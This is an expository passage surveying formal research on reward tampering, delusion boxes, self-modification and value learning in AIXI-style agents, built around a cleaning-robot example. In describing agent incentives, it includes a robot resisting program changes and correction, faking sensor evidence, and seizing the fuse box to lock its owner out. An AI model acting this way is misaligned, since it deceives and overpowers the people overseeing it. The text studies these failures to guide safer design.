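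If there is a 1% chance per step that the cleaning robot's owner permanently replaces its program with the simpleton, the robot can expect a total reward of about 63 over 100 steps. If it could cut the risk to 0.1% by hiding behind the sofa, it could expect about 95. Cleaning adds nothing to either total because the box already supplies the full reward.

Ring and Orseau conclude much more broadly that optimal real-world reward maximizers with a delusion box can behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They consider it reasonable to assume that learning agents will behave similarly, and identically in the limit.

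The equivalence depends heavily on the simpleton earning nothing. In the Simpleton Gambit, the simpleton is rewarded, and the two agents choose differently. If the environment guaranteed the hiding robot a reward of 1 at all 100 steps for becoming a simpleton, a reward maximizer would accept, because 100 is more than 95. A survival agent would refuse any such offer. The agents would also respond differently to a software update that left the robot's use of the box intact. The reward maximizer would lose no reward, but the survival agent would resist the update as it would resist deletion, because any change to $c_0$ reduces its utility to 0.

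The step from the optimal agent to the learning agent is also weak, because Ring and Orseau do not prove it and a learning agent may never discover the box or the threats to its code. Without the special conditions, only a claim about incentives remains. An agent that can fake its reward, and would lose that ability if someone changed its program, has a strong reason to stop people from changing it.

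The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a conflict that the reward maximizer does not, because the box hides true observations that they may need to survive. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needed. It might also pursue its goal without the box, unless that was too dangerous. For the predictor, they construct another special case, in which the simpleton passes true observations through the box. Becoming a simpleton would then cause many prediction errors, so the predictor protects its code, but it also makes errors whenever it looks at the outside world. In their conclusion, Ring and Orseau describe all three agents as "mere survival agents", although they had called the goal-seeker's case less clear.

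In Statement 7, Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent would not turn itself into a simpleton. To simplify the argument, they replace it with a related agent that gets utility 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. As a simpleton, this agent would receive only a predictable 0, so it has to survive to gain utility. It also needs surprises. A survival agent would be satisfied in a sealed cupboard where nothing ever happened, but the surprise-seeker would have to leave to gain any utility. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes the knowledge-seeker somewhat more timid, but that it otherwise behaves as designed.

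### Whether an agent would rewrite its own goal

So far, each agent has kept its utility function while its environment or its code changed around it. Hibbard asked whether an agent whose utility function protects it from self-delusion might swap that function for one that doesn't. In Hibbard's model, a policy $\pi$ responds to a history $h$ by choosing both an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ that will make the next choice. Its value is

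$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha') \quad\text{where}\quad \langle a', \pi' \rangle = \pi(h)$$

The value after an action is again an average over the possible observations. The same $u$ appears at every level of the recursion, so the agent uses its current goal to evaluate everything its successors might do. The agent's policy, $\pi^*$, chooses the action and next policy that together have the highest value.

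By Proposition 4, $\pi^*$ never replaces itself if the discount $\gamma$ is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. If some other policy $\pi'$ were strictly better, there would have to be an observation after which $\pi'$ did strictly better than $\pi^*$. Since both policies would have the same history and the same utility up to that point, $\pi'$ would have to make a better choice there. That is impossible because $\pi^*$ makes the best available choice at every history.

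The proposition applies to any utility function $u$, including a reward maximizer's. It is also compatible with learning. Hibbard explains that an agent improves its predictions by looking back at its history, which the framework already provides for, but evaluates a change of goal by looking forward.

The ban on reading the program prevents the environment from offering the Simpleton Gambit. The assumption of a constant discount rules out a conflict between the agent and its later self. At every step, Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer looks a fixed number of steps ahead, so its later self may give up a reward that the present agent wants in exchange for one beyond the present agent's horizon. The present agent would then have a reason to rewrite its later self.

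### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found a weakness in the assumption about strict improvement. The assumption breaks every tie in favor of leaving the program alone, so Hibbard proved only that one optimal policy doesn't modify itself, and other optimal policies might. Everitt and colleagues also point out that Hibbard's statement holds even for an agent that knows nothing about what a modification would do to it.

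Their model lets the agent choose its next policy or its next utility function at every step. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but predicts its own later actions as if it would never change.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would act.

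The cleaning robot shows how they differ. Its utility is 1 when it picks up dirt and 0 otherwise, and averages 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights of all future steps add up to 10. The robot can keep this utility function or switch to one that assigns 1 to everything. After switching, it would have no reason to clean, and we can assume it would sit still from the next step on.

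| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic robot correctly calculates that it will be perfectly satisfied after the switch. Its mistake, from the owner's point of view, is to use the new utility function to evaluate the switch. The ignorant robot expects to keep cleaning whether or not it switches, so it might switch by accident. The realistic robot predicts that after switching it would sit on a dirty floor, and it scores that future by the dirt it would pick up, which is only the amount it collects in one last step.

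Everitt and colleagues prove this in general. By Theorem 14, always switching to the constant utility function is optimal for a hedonistic agent. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with the number 1. It then only has to prevent anyone from changing the function back, and in the worst case it becomes a survival agent. By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications. By Theorem 16, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies that also act optimally by its original utility function. This holds for every optimal policy, but only along the course of events that the agent's own actions produce.

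They conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges them by its current utility function. Theorem 16 proves the "if" direction. The "only if" direction is less rigorous, because it relies on two kinds of agent that can go wrong, and an ignorant agent may avoid harm by luck. Still, the result shows which assumptions Omohundro's argument for goal preservation needs.

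"Harmless" also has a narrow meaning here. Theorem 16 assumes that the agent's self-modifications cannot affect what it observes, which again rules out the Simpleton Gambit. A realistic reward maximizer would accept the Gambit, since it would foresee the higher rewards and value them by its current goal. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with observations. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic chess program, which keeps its goal of maximizing reward, might still alter the chessboard program to give it reward when it isn't winning.

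A realistic agent keeps its original goal, which is a drawback if the designers chose the wrong one, because the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may also remove any exploration routine they built in, since random exploration usually lowers its expected utility. Ordinary learning, such as a Q-learner updating its estimates, does not count as self-modification in this sense, because a single fixed rule determines how the agent responds to each history.

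All of these proofs also assume that the agent can work out exactly what its successor would do. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied agents that approve a rewrite only if they can find a proof about it. They warn that an agent with too much power to reason about itself can become inconsistent and approve obviously bad rewrites, while one with too little cannot approve obviously good ones. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the 2016 model to imperfectly rational agents and assumes the worst case, in which they can modify themselves without limit.

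### Agents that the world runs

Ring and Orseau's mortal agents still had an infinitely fast computer outside the world to run their code. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed it in 2012. They first put the agent's code and memory into the environment, which immediately rules out a universally best reward maximizer. For any agent, there is an environment that recognizes its code and pays it 0 forever while paying every other agent 1. They then let the environment run the code too. The value of a sequence of agent states $\pi_{<t}$ becomes

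$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

Unlike AIXI's rule, this rule has no maximum over actions, because the environment computes whatever the agent does next. Only the initial program, up to a fixed length, can be optimized. In Orseau and Ring's view, only the process that writes that program, such as a team of programmers, makes a genuine choice, and the programmers are also part of the environment.

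One example is a survival agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a "heart", a pattern that moving shapes from outside can destroy. The best initial arrangement of the square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it need not represent that goal.

In a second 2012 paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment alter only the agent's memory. They show that in some environments only truly random behavior is optimal. For example, a robot might have to go through two different doors but lose its memory after every step. If the doors look the same each time, a deterministic robot will always pick the same one, while a robot that tosses a coin will eventually go through both.

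AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some environments stop producing output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that for a value-maximizing agent, dying in this way is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 forever.

Because death is worth 0, whether the agent avoids or seeks it depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative. A robot that earns 0.5 per step will avoid certain death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it will earn $-0.5$ per step, and death becomes the best option. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same subtraction would not affect the agent's behavior. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it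 became capable enough to do so, though they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. A delusion box would weaken the tripwire, because an agent that can feed itself a reward of 0 at every step gets the same value from staying alive as from dying.

Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI becomes overconfident about its safety. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that its charger is safe and that the charger has a 10% chance of destroying it at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of only about 11%, even if that hypothesis is true, because it could not survive to observe the evidence that would confirm it. AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it actually takes falls to zero in the long run, though it can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, provided it never jumps. If AIXI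 kept tampering in risky ways and surviving, its estimate of the risk would therefore gradually fall, and the prospect of catastrophe would stop deterring it as Hutter had expected.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that treating the shortfall as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as treating it as death. They calculate expected utilities with methods from imprecise probability theory and recover AIXI's standard recursive value as a special case.

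Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, return to the older complaint that AIXI treats itself as outside its world, like someone playing a video game. They doubt that the space-time model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They prefer reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI developed in 2015. It uses a special oracle that gives the agent and its possible environments the same level of computability, so the agent can be part of the world it models. But it still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat repeated self-improvement.

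They also analyze the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence, as if the same laws produced both. They test it on a world that returns each action as the next reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this pattern, but for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero. This failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and nobody has determined whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment.

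## Dewey's case for replacing reward maximizers with value learners

A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, keeps whatever goal it starts with. If that goal is to maximize reward, keeping it does not help get the owner's floors cleaned. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed giving capable agents a different kind of goal.

Dewey wrote the paper at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. He was motivated by I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion, in which very capable machines repeatedly improve themselves. Dewey reasoned that if this happened, the fate of human values would depend on those machines' goals.

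### The argument against reward

Dewey treats agents as physical objects. He uses the term "agent implementation" for a structure that runs an agent's program on the history it remembers, sends out an action, and records the next observation, as long as nothing in the world destroys or alters the structure. Its environment is the real world, which engineers can partly shape but can't define as they please. Dewey thinks the difference between a program and the machine running it matters for a very capable agent, which will model, defend and improve its own machinery, though it may not matter for narrow systems.

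Dewey's first premise is that a reward maximizer's final goal is to maximize expected reward in any way it can. People often think that such an agent has no goal of its own and picks one up from its environment, which Dewey says is not strictly true. The cleaning robot may learn that picking up dirt is useful, but only as a means to reward. The premise is true by definition for an agent that plans by adding up predicted rewards, but it is much less obvious for a system whose designers used reward only to train it.

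The second premise is that achieving human goals is not naturally a means to reward. Clean floors are connected to the number in the robot's memory cell only through the sensor and wire that its designers installed. The designers have to arrange the world so that reward arrives only when people get what they want, and keep it arranged that way.

A reward-maximizing agent would benefit from breaking this arrangement, because it could then collect reward whether or not anyone's goals were met. Greater intelligence makes the robot better at cleaning, as long as cleaning is its best source of reward. It also makes the robot better at getting around the restrictions, and Dewey warns that it could set off an intelligence explosion that leaves the robot far beyond anyone's ability to contain it. He concludes that reinforcement learning is not appropriate for a general AI in the real world, because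 no amount of careful design can produce a reinforcement learner that works toward human goals when nothing forces it to.

These premises support the claim about incentives well, but they don't establish how capable an agent has to be before tampering yields more reward than working, or whether every possible safeguard would fail. Everitt and Hutter (2018) were more hopeful in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. They list wireheading and delusion boxes among the reasons people give for calling reinforcement learning inherently unsafe, and describe ways to remove the source of each type of problem.

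### What a self-rewarding agent does next

Dewey argues in a footnote that a robot with its contacts bridged would stay active and could still cause trouble. He thinks the usual comparison with drug users is misleading, because pleasure satiates people and makes them less active. A planner that has secured its reward still tries to maximize expected future reward, which it could lose. Dewey expects it to acquire energy, space, time and freedom from interference, so that nobody can stop it from rewarding itself.

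The hiding robot in Ring and Orseau's survival argument has a 0.1% risk per step of losing its program, so it expects a total reward of about 95 over 100 steps. If it could cut the risk to 0.01% by taking over the fuse box and locking the owner out, it would expect about 99.5. Its reward per step is already at the maximum, so it can increase its expected total only by lowering the risk, which gives it a motive to take over.

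Each further reduction in risk is worth less than the last, and an attempt to lock the owner out might get the robot switched off. So the footnote gives a good reason to expect such an agent to stay active, but how far it would go to reduce risk depends on drawbacks and dangers Dewey doesn't estimate.

Dewey reported that most people at the conference followed the basic argument, but almost nobody was convinced that the problem was urgent or solvable. Some replied that their systems had many reward signals, such as hunger, boredom and loneliness, but an agent that adds up several signals would still have a reason to seize control of the channels that deliver them.

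### Three decision rules

Dewey compares three agents that plan in the same way and differ only in how they score a possible future. In the notation used so far, $h$ is the history up to now, $a$ is a possible next action, and $h'$ is a complete history that begins with $ha$ and runs to the end of the agent's life at step $m$. Each agent chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid ha)\, S(h')$$

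where $S$ is the score:

| Agent | Score $S(h')$ |
|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | $r_k + \dots + r_m$ |
| Observation-utility maximizer | $U(h')$ |
| Value learner | $\sum_U P(U \mid h')\, U(h')$ |

Unlike AIXI's rule, Dewey's has no maximum over later actions. AIXI's rule assumes that the agent will keep maximizing reward for the rest of its life, but a physical agent might not, because something may alter it. Dewey's agents therefore predict their own later actions by induction, along with everything else, an idea he credits to Peter de Blanc. He also replaces AIXI's preference for short programs with an unspecified "appropriate distribution" $P$.

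The first agent ignores everything in a history except the rewards. The second, which Dewey adapted from work by Nick Hay, has a fixed utility function that can use the whole record of actions and observations. This function has to do a lot of work. It must estimate how probable each real-world outcome is, given the history, and then average the values of those outcomes. In a draft that circulated in April 2011, Dewey wrote this out. With $V(r)$ for the value of an outcome $r$, the formula is

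$$U(h') = \sum_r P(r \mid h')\, V(r)$$

The drawback of the second agent is that someone has to write $U$ in advance. Reward seemed to avoid this, since an owner can reward good work without being able to define it. Dewey designed the value learner to recover that advantage. Its designers supply a pool of possible utility functions and a rule, $P(U \mid h')$, that assigns each one a probability given what has happened. The rule determines which events count as evidence about the right goal.

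For a reward maximizer, reward is both evidence of what the owner wants and what the agent tries to maximize. A value learner uses its evidence only to learn what the owner wants, so Dewey concludes that it has no reason to look for evidence that its goal is an easy one. He adds that the agent can't purposely make any utility function more probable through its actions as long as $P$ obeys the axioms of probability. However, Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, set out conditions under which some agents do have a motive to steer what they learn.

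### Eight small objects on the floor

Suppose the cleaning robot has ten steps left and finds eight small plastic objects on the floor. They could be rubbish, or they could be part of a child's game. It has two candidate utility functions. $U_{\text{clear}}$ counts the objects removed from the floor, and $U_{\text{keep}}$ counts the objects still there at the end. On the evidence so far, the first has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. The robot has three courses of action:

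- **Clear the floor now.** The robot picks up all eight objects, and the nozzle sensor pays a reward of 8.
- **Ask the owner and obey.** Finding the owner takes four steps. If the answer is "clear it", which the robot expects with probability 0.6, it has time to pick up six objects. If the answer is "leave it", it picks up none.
- **Bridge the contacts.** This takes one step and pays a reward of 1 at each of the other nine. The objects stay where they are.

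The three rules give these values:

| Course of action | Reward maximizer | Fixed $U_{\text{clear}}$ | Value learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the floor now | 8 | **8** | 4.8 |
| Ask and obey | 3.6 | 3.6 | **6.8** |
| Bridge the contacts | **9** | 0 | 3.2 |

The reward maximizer bridges the contacts. If it had not yet worked out its own wiring, it could have taken only the first two courses, and it would have cleared the floor. Its owner would have seen no sign of trouble until it became clever enough to find the third. The robot with a fixed $U_{\text{clear}}$ gains nothing from bridging the contacts, because that removes no objects. But it clears the floor without asking, which destroys a game if the objects belong to one.

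The value learner asks before acting because asking has the highest expected score. Clearing the floor at once scores 8 if $U_{\text{clear}}$ is right and 0 if it isn't, which averages to 4.8. If the robot asks, the answer becomes part of its history and gives all the weight to one utility function. It then scores 6 if the answer is "clear it" and $U_{\text{clear}}$ gets the weight, or 8 if the answer is "leave it" and $U_{\text{keep}}$ does, for an average of $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 8 = 6.8$. Bridging the contacts averages 3.2, only because it leaves the floor alone, as doing nothing would. If the robot were more than 80% sure that the objects were rubbish, it would clear the floor at once rather than spend four steps asking.

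The robot asks first only if it evaluates each possible future with the weights that will hold at the end of that future. If it applied today's weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to every future, asking would be worth only 3.92, and it would clear the floor without asking. The web essay *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work. If the drone judges by its present mixture of goals, finding out is a waste of effort, because neither destination is better than the other.

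The hedonistic agent scores the future with its later goals, so it switches to a utility function that is always satisfied. The value learner also scores the future with later goals, but its designers fixed $P(U \mid h')$, the rule for turning histories into weights, in advance. The robot uses that same rule when it evaluates its plans, so it can't raise its score by overwriting a number in its memory. Everitt and colleagues warn that a less careful design would fail in the opposite way. If learning simply replaced the agent's current utility function with a new one, a realistic agent would judge the replacement by its current function and modify itself to stop learning.

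*Value learners & wireheading* also observes that the third rule is a special case of the second. The weighted sum $\sum_U P(U \mid h')\,U(h')$ is itself a function that assigns each history a number, so a value learner is an observation-utility maximizer with a complicated $U$. Anything that can go wrong with an observation-utility maximizer can therefore go wrong with a value learner. Dewey added a way to write down such a $U$ without first knowing which utility function is correct.

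The essay also objects on practical grounds that the formula takes its weights from the end of the agent's life, which is further ahead than any real planner can look. A robot that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead would have the same reason as Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer to rewrite its later self, so the value learner's good properties are hard to keep in an approximation. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, which credits the 2011 proposal to Dewey, presents the method as practical only for an AI that can already run a research program into human values.

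### Why the second agent might leave itself alone

Dewey considers three things that an observation-utility maximizer could tamper with. The first is its utility function, $U$. He argues that the agent would probably reject any change to $U$, unlike the reward maximizer, which seizes control of its reward. As in Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, the agent judges the change by the $U$ it has now. Everitt and colleagues later proved this for agents that foresee what a modification would do to them. Dewey's rule has the agent predict its own later behavior, so this part of his argument is sound.

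Dewey says a similar argument covers memory. A robot that wrote "floor clean" into its own records would mislead its later self, which would then clean less. This argument works if $h'$ is the true sequence of actions and observations. If the robot instead predicted what its memory would contain and scored that, a false record would be as good as a true one. Dewey's formula uses the true sequence, but a builder could easily end up with a machine that scores its predicted memory, since a physical agent can access its past only through its memory.

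Dewey acknowledges that sensors are a harder problem. He answers that a "properly designed" $U$ takes the reliability of the sensors into account. If the agent tampers with them, its history will contain evidence of the tampering, and $U$ will no longer rely on their readings.

Suppose the robot has not cleaned yet, and $U$ assigns a probability of 0.1 to the floor being clean. The camera is right 95% of the time. One picture of a clean floor raises the probability to about 0.68, and a second, with an independent chance of error, raises it to about 0.98. If the robot first glues a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, every picture will show a clean floor whatever the floor's actual state. The pictures are then no evidence, so a well-designed $U$ leaves the probability at 0.1 and the robot gains nothing. But if the designers did not account for this trick, $U$ will count the pictures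 as evidence and reach 0.98 after two of them.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent fits Dewey's second rule because it has a utility function over histories, but it still uses the delusion box because of how that function is designed. The function tests for success using only observations, which the box can fake. Every program the agent sends to the box is part of an action, so a test that also used actions could have the evidence needed to discount the fakes. Hibbard wrote in 2012 that utility has to depend on both actions and observations. This helps only if the utility function is also designed to identify faked observations from the actions.

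Dewey's agent contains two separate bodies of knowledge about the world. $P$ predicts what the agent will observe and improves as the agent learns, while the knowledge of sensors and outcomes built into $U$ stays as the designers left it. Sensor tampering raises the agent's utility when $P$ correctly predicts that a trick will produce clear pictures and $U$ scores them as if no trick had been used. A more capable agent will find more such tricks. Dewey had made the same complaint about reward, that a more intelligent agent is harder to hold to its designers' purpose.

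Dewey says that with a perfect $U$, we would never work at cross-purposes with the agent unless we later changed our minds about its goals. But his specification for $U$ is extremely demanding, since $U$ has to infer distant events from local observations and distinguish between any two outcomes that people value differently. One reader of the revised paper objected that a framework's problems can always lie in the parts its author leaves for later, and pointed to the two unspecified probability functions. Dewey concedes much of this in his conclusion, where he writes that the framework is not a full design for a safe agent and that choosing the distributions and the pool of utility functions is crucial and far from trivial.

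### The dispute of April 2011

Much of the paper's defense of the second agent answers readers' objections to the draft. Few of these critics disputed the draft's appendix on how very intelligent reward maximizers behave badly, but they doubted that the proposed replacements were any different.

On April 25, Tyler (2011) recommended the draft in a newsgroup thread named after it, *Learning What to Value*, as one of the most important papers on the philosophy of machine intelligence he had seen lately. Welch replied the same day, complaining about the missing citations and arguing that an observation-utility maximizer has to contain hardware that calculates expected value. He thought one could then regard it as two machines, one that calculates the value and another that picks actions to maximize the first machine's output, whether or not the calculator is considered part of the agent. An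 agent of unlimited intelligence would realize that it can modify the calculator, so he thought the argument of the appendix applied again.

Dewey answered that being able to do something does not give an agent a reason to do it. A reward maximizer chooses actions to increase its future rewards, so it has a reason to manipulate the rewarder. An agent that compares futures using its present utility function has no similar reason to tamper with that function, because it is not trying to make the function output a high number later.

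Dewey was right about agents that plan. His formula defines a realistic agent, while the hedonistic agent is Welch's second machine, which maximizes whatever the calculator will output.

But Welch thought practical AI would learn from experience which actions had led to reward, rather than search through predicted futures. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way to estimate its chance of winning from any position. Suppose a circuit inside the robot calculates $U_{\text{clear}}$ and passes the result to a Q-learner as its reward. If the robot happens to short the circuit, the learner receives a high number and raises its estimate of the value of shorting the circuit. The update doesn't use the original function. Putting the circuit inside the agent therefore gives no protection, and Welch's objection holds for this kind of machine.

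Welch did not think the problem was fatal. He suggested that some designs might tie the value calculation so closely to the rest of the machine that an agent tampering with it would break itself before it could benefit. He expected that designers would have to keep improving such workarounds as agents became more intelligent.

Tyler took a position between the two. He didn't think every such system would wirehead, but he thought these probably would unless their designers took special care. In his view, the more obvious danger for a utility maximizer was faked utility. He asked how one would tell a system to maximize temperature, for example, rather than a proxy for it or the system's own perception of it. A robot whose utility function was intact could still fake a high temperature by holding a match to its thermometer.

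This was the strongest objection because it doesn't require the agent to alter its utility function. In the exchange, Dewey thanked Tyler and admitted that his account of wireheading was evidently unconvincing. The published footnote on sensors comes closest to a reply, but it assumes a $U$ that already accounts for when a thermometer is unreliable. It doesn't explain how designers could get the $U$ they need.

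Tyler also argued that the two kinds of agent can do the same things. He had first given Welch an example in which they differ. An agent has twice taken action D and received a reward of 1, and has twice taken action E and received 3. A reward maximizer will probably choose E next, whereas a designer could write a utility function that ranks D higher. Welch replied that the designer could equally well have rewarded D. Tyler came to agree that someone who controlled the reward function, and could give a reward maximizer false memories from before its "birth", could train it to produce any finite set of responses to given observations. He thought this undermined the idea that the two kinds of agent behave in characteristically different ways.

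A robot that has learned to clear floors because clearing earns reward will act just like one that values clear floors, but only while clearing remains its best source of reward. Their behavior will diverge once the robots can bridge the contacts to trigger reward directly. To prevent this, the trainer would have to give the reward-driven robot false memories convincing enough that it never expected bridging to produce reward, and those beliefs would have to survive everything it learned afterward. In a mailing-list message, Tyler (2014) still held that it makes little theoretical difference whether the score comes from the environment or from an internal utility function.

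Hibbard's objection, which he posted on the AGI mailing list, was mathematical. He took an observation-utility maximizer and defined rewards for it. At every step before the last, the reward is 0. At the last step it is the agent's expected utility:

$$r_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i < m, \qquad r_m = \sum_r P(r \mid h')\, V(r)$$

Putting these rewards into the first decision rule gives the second, so the two agents behave identically. Hibbard asked whether the appendix should apply to both if every utility maximizer is a reward maximizer.

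Dewey replied that rewards in this framework are part of the agent's observations and come from the environment, so an agent with $r_m$ set equal to a formula is not a reward maximizer. The construction was therefore incorrect, and the conclusion did not follow.

Dewey had the stronger argument in this exchange too. Hibbard's algebra is correct, but the agent does not receive the number he calls a reward through any channel, so it has no channel to seize. If a computer on the wall calculated the same formula and radioed the result to the agent, the number would be a real reward. The agent would then be trying to maximize a number it receives, so it would have a reason to tamper with the computer or the radio.

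Hibbard's 2012 paper describes Dewey's result inconsistently. In one place, Hibbard says Dewey argued that agents with human-designed utility functions will change their environments to score well without doing what their designers intended. In another, he limits the claim to reinforcement-learning agents. Dewey made only the narrower claim, and he proposed human-designed utility functions as the remedy.

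### Any agent can be a utility maximizer

The draft also contained an admission that is missing from the published paper. Dewey wrote that it would be convenient to show that all observation-utility maximizers behave in some characteristic way, as reward maximizers do. He could not, because every agent is an observation-utility maximizer. To prove it, take any agent, with a program $A$ that chooses an action after each history. Then define

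$$U(h') = 1 \text{ if every action in } h' \text{ is the one } A \text{ would choose}, \quad U(h') = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

An agent that maximizes this $U$ does whatever $A$ does. Everitt and colleagues use nearly the same construction to show that an agent able to choose its future utility function can bring about any future behavior.

Some readers thought the proof was a trick. One objected that the new agent finds its action by simulating $A$, then assigns that action a utility of 1 and performs it, so the utility doesn't affect the choice. Tyler defended the proof because the agent does assign utilities and pick the action with the highest. Both were right, since the construction shows that the second rule can express any behavior but doesn't explain why an agent behaves as it does.

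It also limits what Dewey can claim. If $A$ is a program that bridges its contacts and then guards them, some utility function makes that behavior optimal. The reward maximizer is itself an observation-utility maximizer, with the sum of the rewards as its $U$, so it can't be true that observation-utility maximizers as a class avoid wireheading. Dewey can say only that some utility functions give no reason to wirehead, whereas an agent whose utility is its observed reward will have a reason whenever tampering yields more reward than working. Dewey claims no more than this in the published paper, which says that the second rule can define agents with many different final goals. Replacing reward with utility lets designers choose a safe goal but does not guarantee that the goal they choose is safe.

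Welch thought that the same construction worked for reward maximizers, by giving the agent a reward of 1 for each action that $A$ would take and 0 for any other. This has the same problem as Hibbard's version. Someone has to deliver the rewards, and an agent that could reward itself would do so whether or not $A$ would.

A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside reinforcement-learning agents, which may hijack their own reward, and considers a future design whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs," citing Dewey on both. Dewey intended his $U$ to do this, but it scores a history of actions and observations. He left open how a machine should get from such a history to the state of the world.

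## Utility computed from a learned model of the world

The same footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions*, which proposes that the agent infer from its history what the world is probably like, and then score that inferred world.

Hibbard got the idea from introspection. While he was writing, he couldn't see his dogs, but he was content because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. His contentment depended on his mental model of the dogs, built from observation, and he would avoid anything that made the model inaccurate. A film on television gives him false observations, but he uses them to update his model of a make-believe world rather than his model of the real one.

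### A model first, then a score

The first step is to find the single program that best explains the history:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the observations in $h$ in response to the actions in $h$, and $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior weight, $2^{-|q|}$ as in AIXI. Suppose the cleaning robot has taken ten pictures of the floor. A 10-bit program that treats each picture as a coin toss gives this sequence a probability of $2^{-10}$, so it scores $2^{-20}$. A 14-bit program that models a patch of dirt staying in place until the robot picks it up gives the sequence a probability of 1/4, so it scores $2^{-16}$. The robot adopts the second program because its better fit outweighs its extra length.

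Unlike AIXI, which keeps a mixture of deterministic programs, this agent keeps one program that can include random events. In practice, Hibbard had in mind dynamic Bayesian networks, which describe a world as a set of variables and give the probabilities of each variable's next value based on the current values and the agent's action.

The second step scores the model's internal states. Writing $q$ for the chosen model and $z$ for a possible sequence of its internal states, the utility of a history is

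$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

The agent can't see the internal states, so it averages the utility of each possible sequence, weighted by its probability given the history.

Dewey left it to the designers to foresee tricks such as the photograph glued over the robot's lens and to build a utility function that discounts them. Hibbard's agent uses the same learned model to predict outcomes and to compute their utility. Once it can predict that a trick will change the camera's picture but not the floor, the trick no longer raises the agent's expected utility.

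This approach doesn't work until the agent has a good model, so Hibbard has it follow a temporary training goal, such as knowledge-seeking, until time step $M$, when it switches to the model-based utility function. Designers can choose $M$ from experience, or the agent can switch when its predictions are accurate enough. In a complicated world, it may keep alternating between the two goals. The separate training phase matters more here than it would for AIXI, because an agent that believes a single model sees no alternatives to test.

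In his first 2012 paper, Hibbard knew of no algorithm that was certain to find the best program. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) gives one. A program can always reproduce the history by listing the observations. If that program is $n$ bits long, it scores $4^{-n}$ under the paper's prior. Any longer program scores lower, because it has a lower prior weight and can't fit the history better than perfectly, so the agent only has to search programs of up to $n$ bits. This search is finite, but the number of candidates doubles with every additional bit.

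### Two small worlds

Hibbard illustrates the proposal with two toy worlds whose variables are all either true (1) or false (0). The first has three variables. At every step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is 1 if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was 1, except that it has a 1% chance of coming out reversed. Without reversals, the world repeats a cycle of seven steps:

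| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $r$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $v$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(If all three are ever 0, they stay at 0 until a reversal restarts the cycle.)

The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. At each step it makes a guess, $a$, of $r$ and can switch on a delusion box that replaces both observations with values it chooses. Its actions don't affect $s$, $v$ or $r$. Its utility is 1 if $a = r$ and 0 otherwise.

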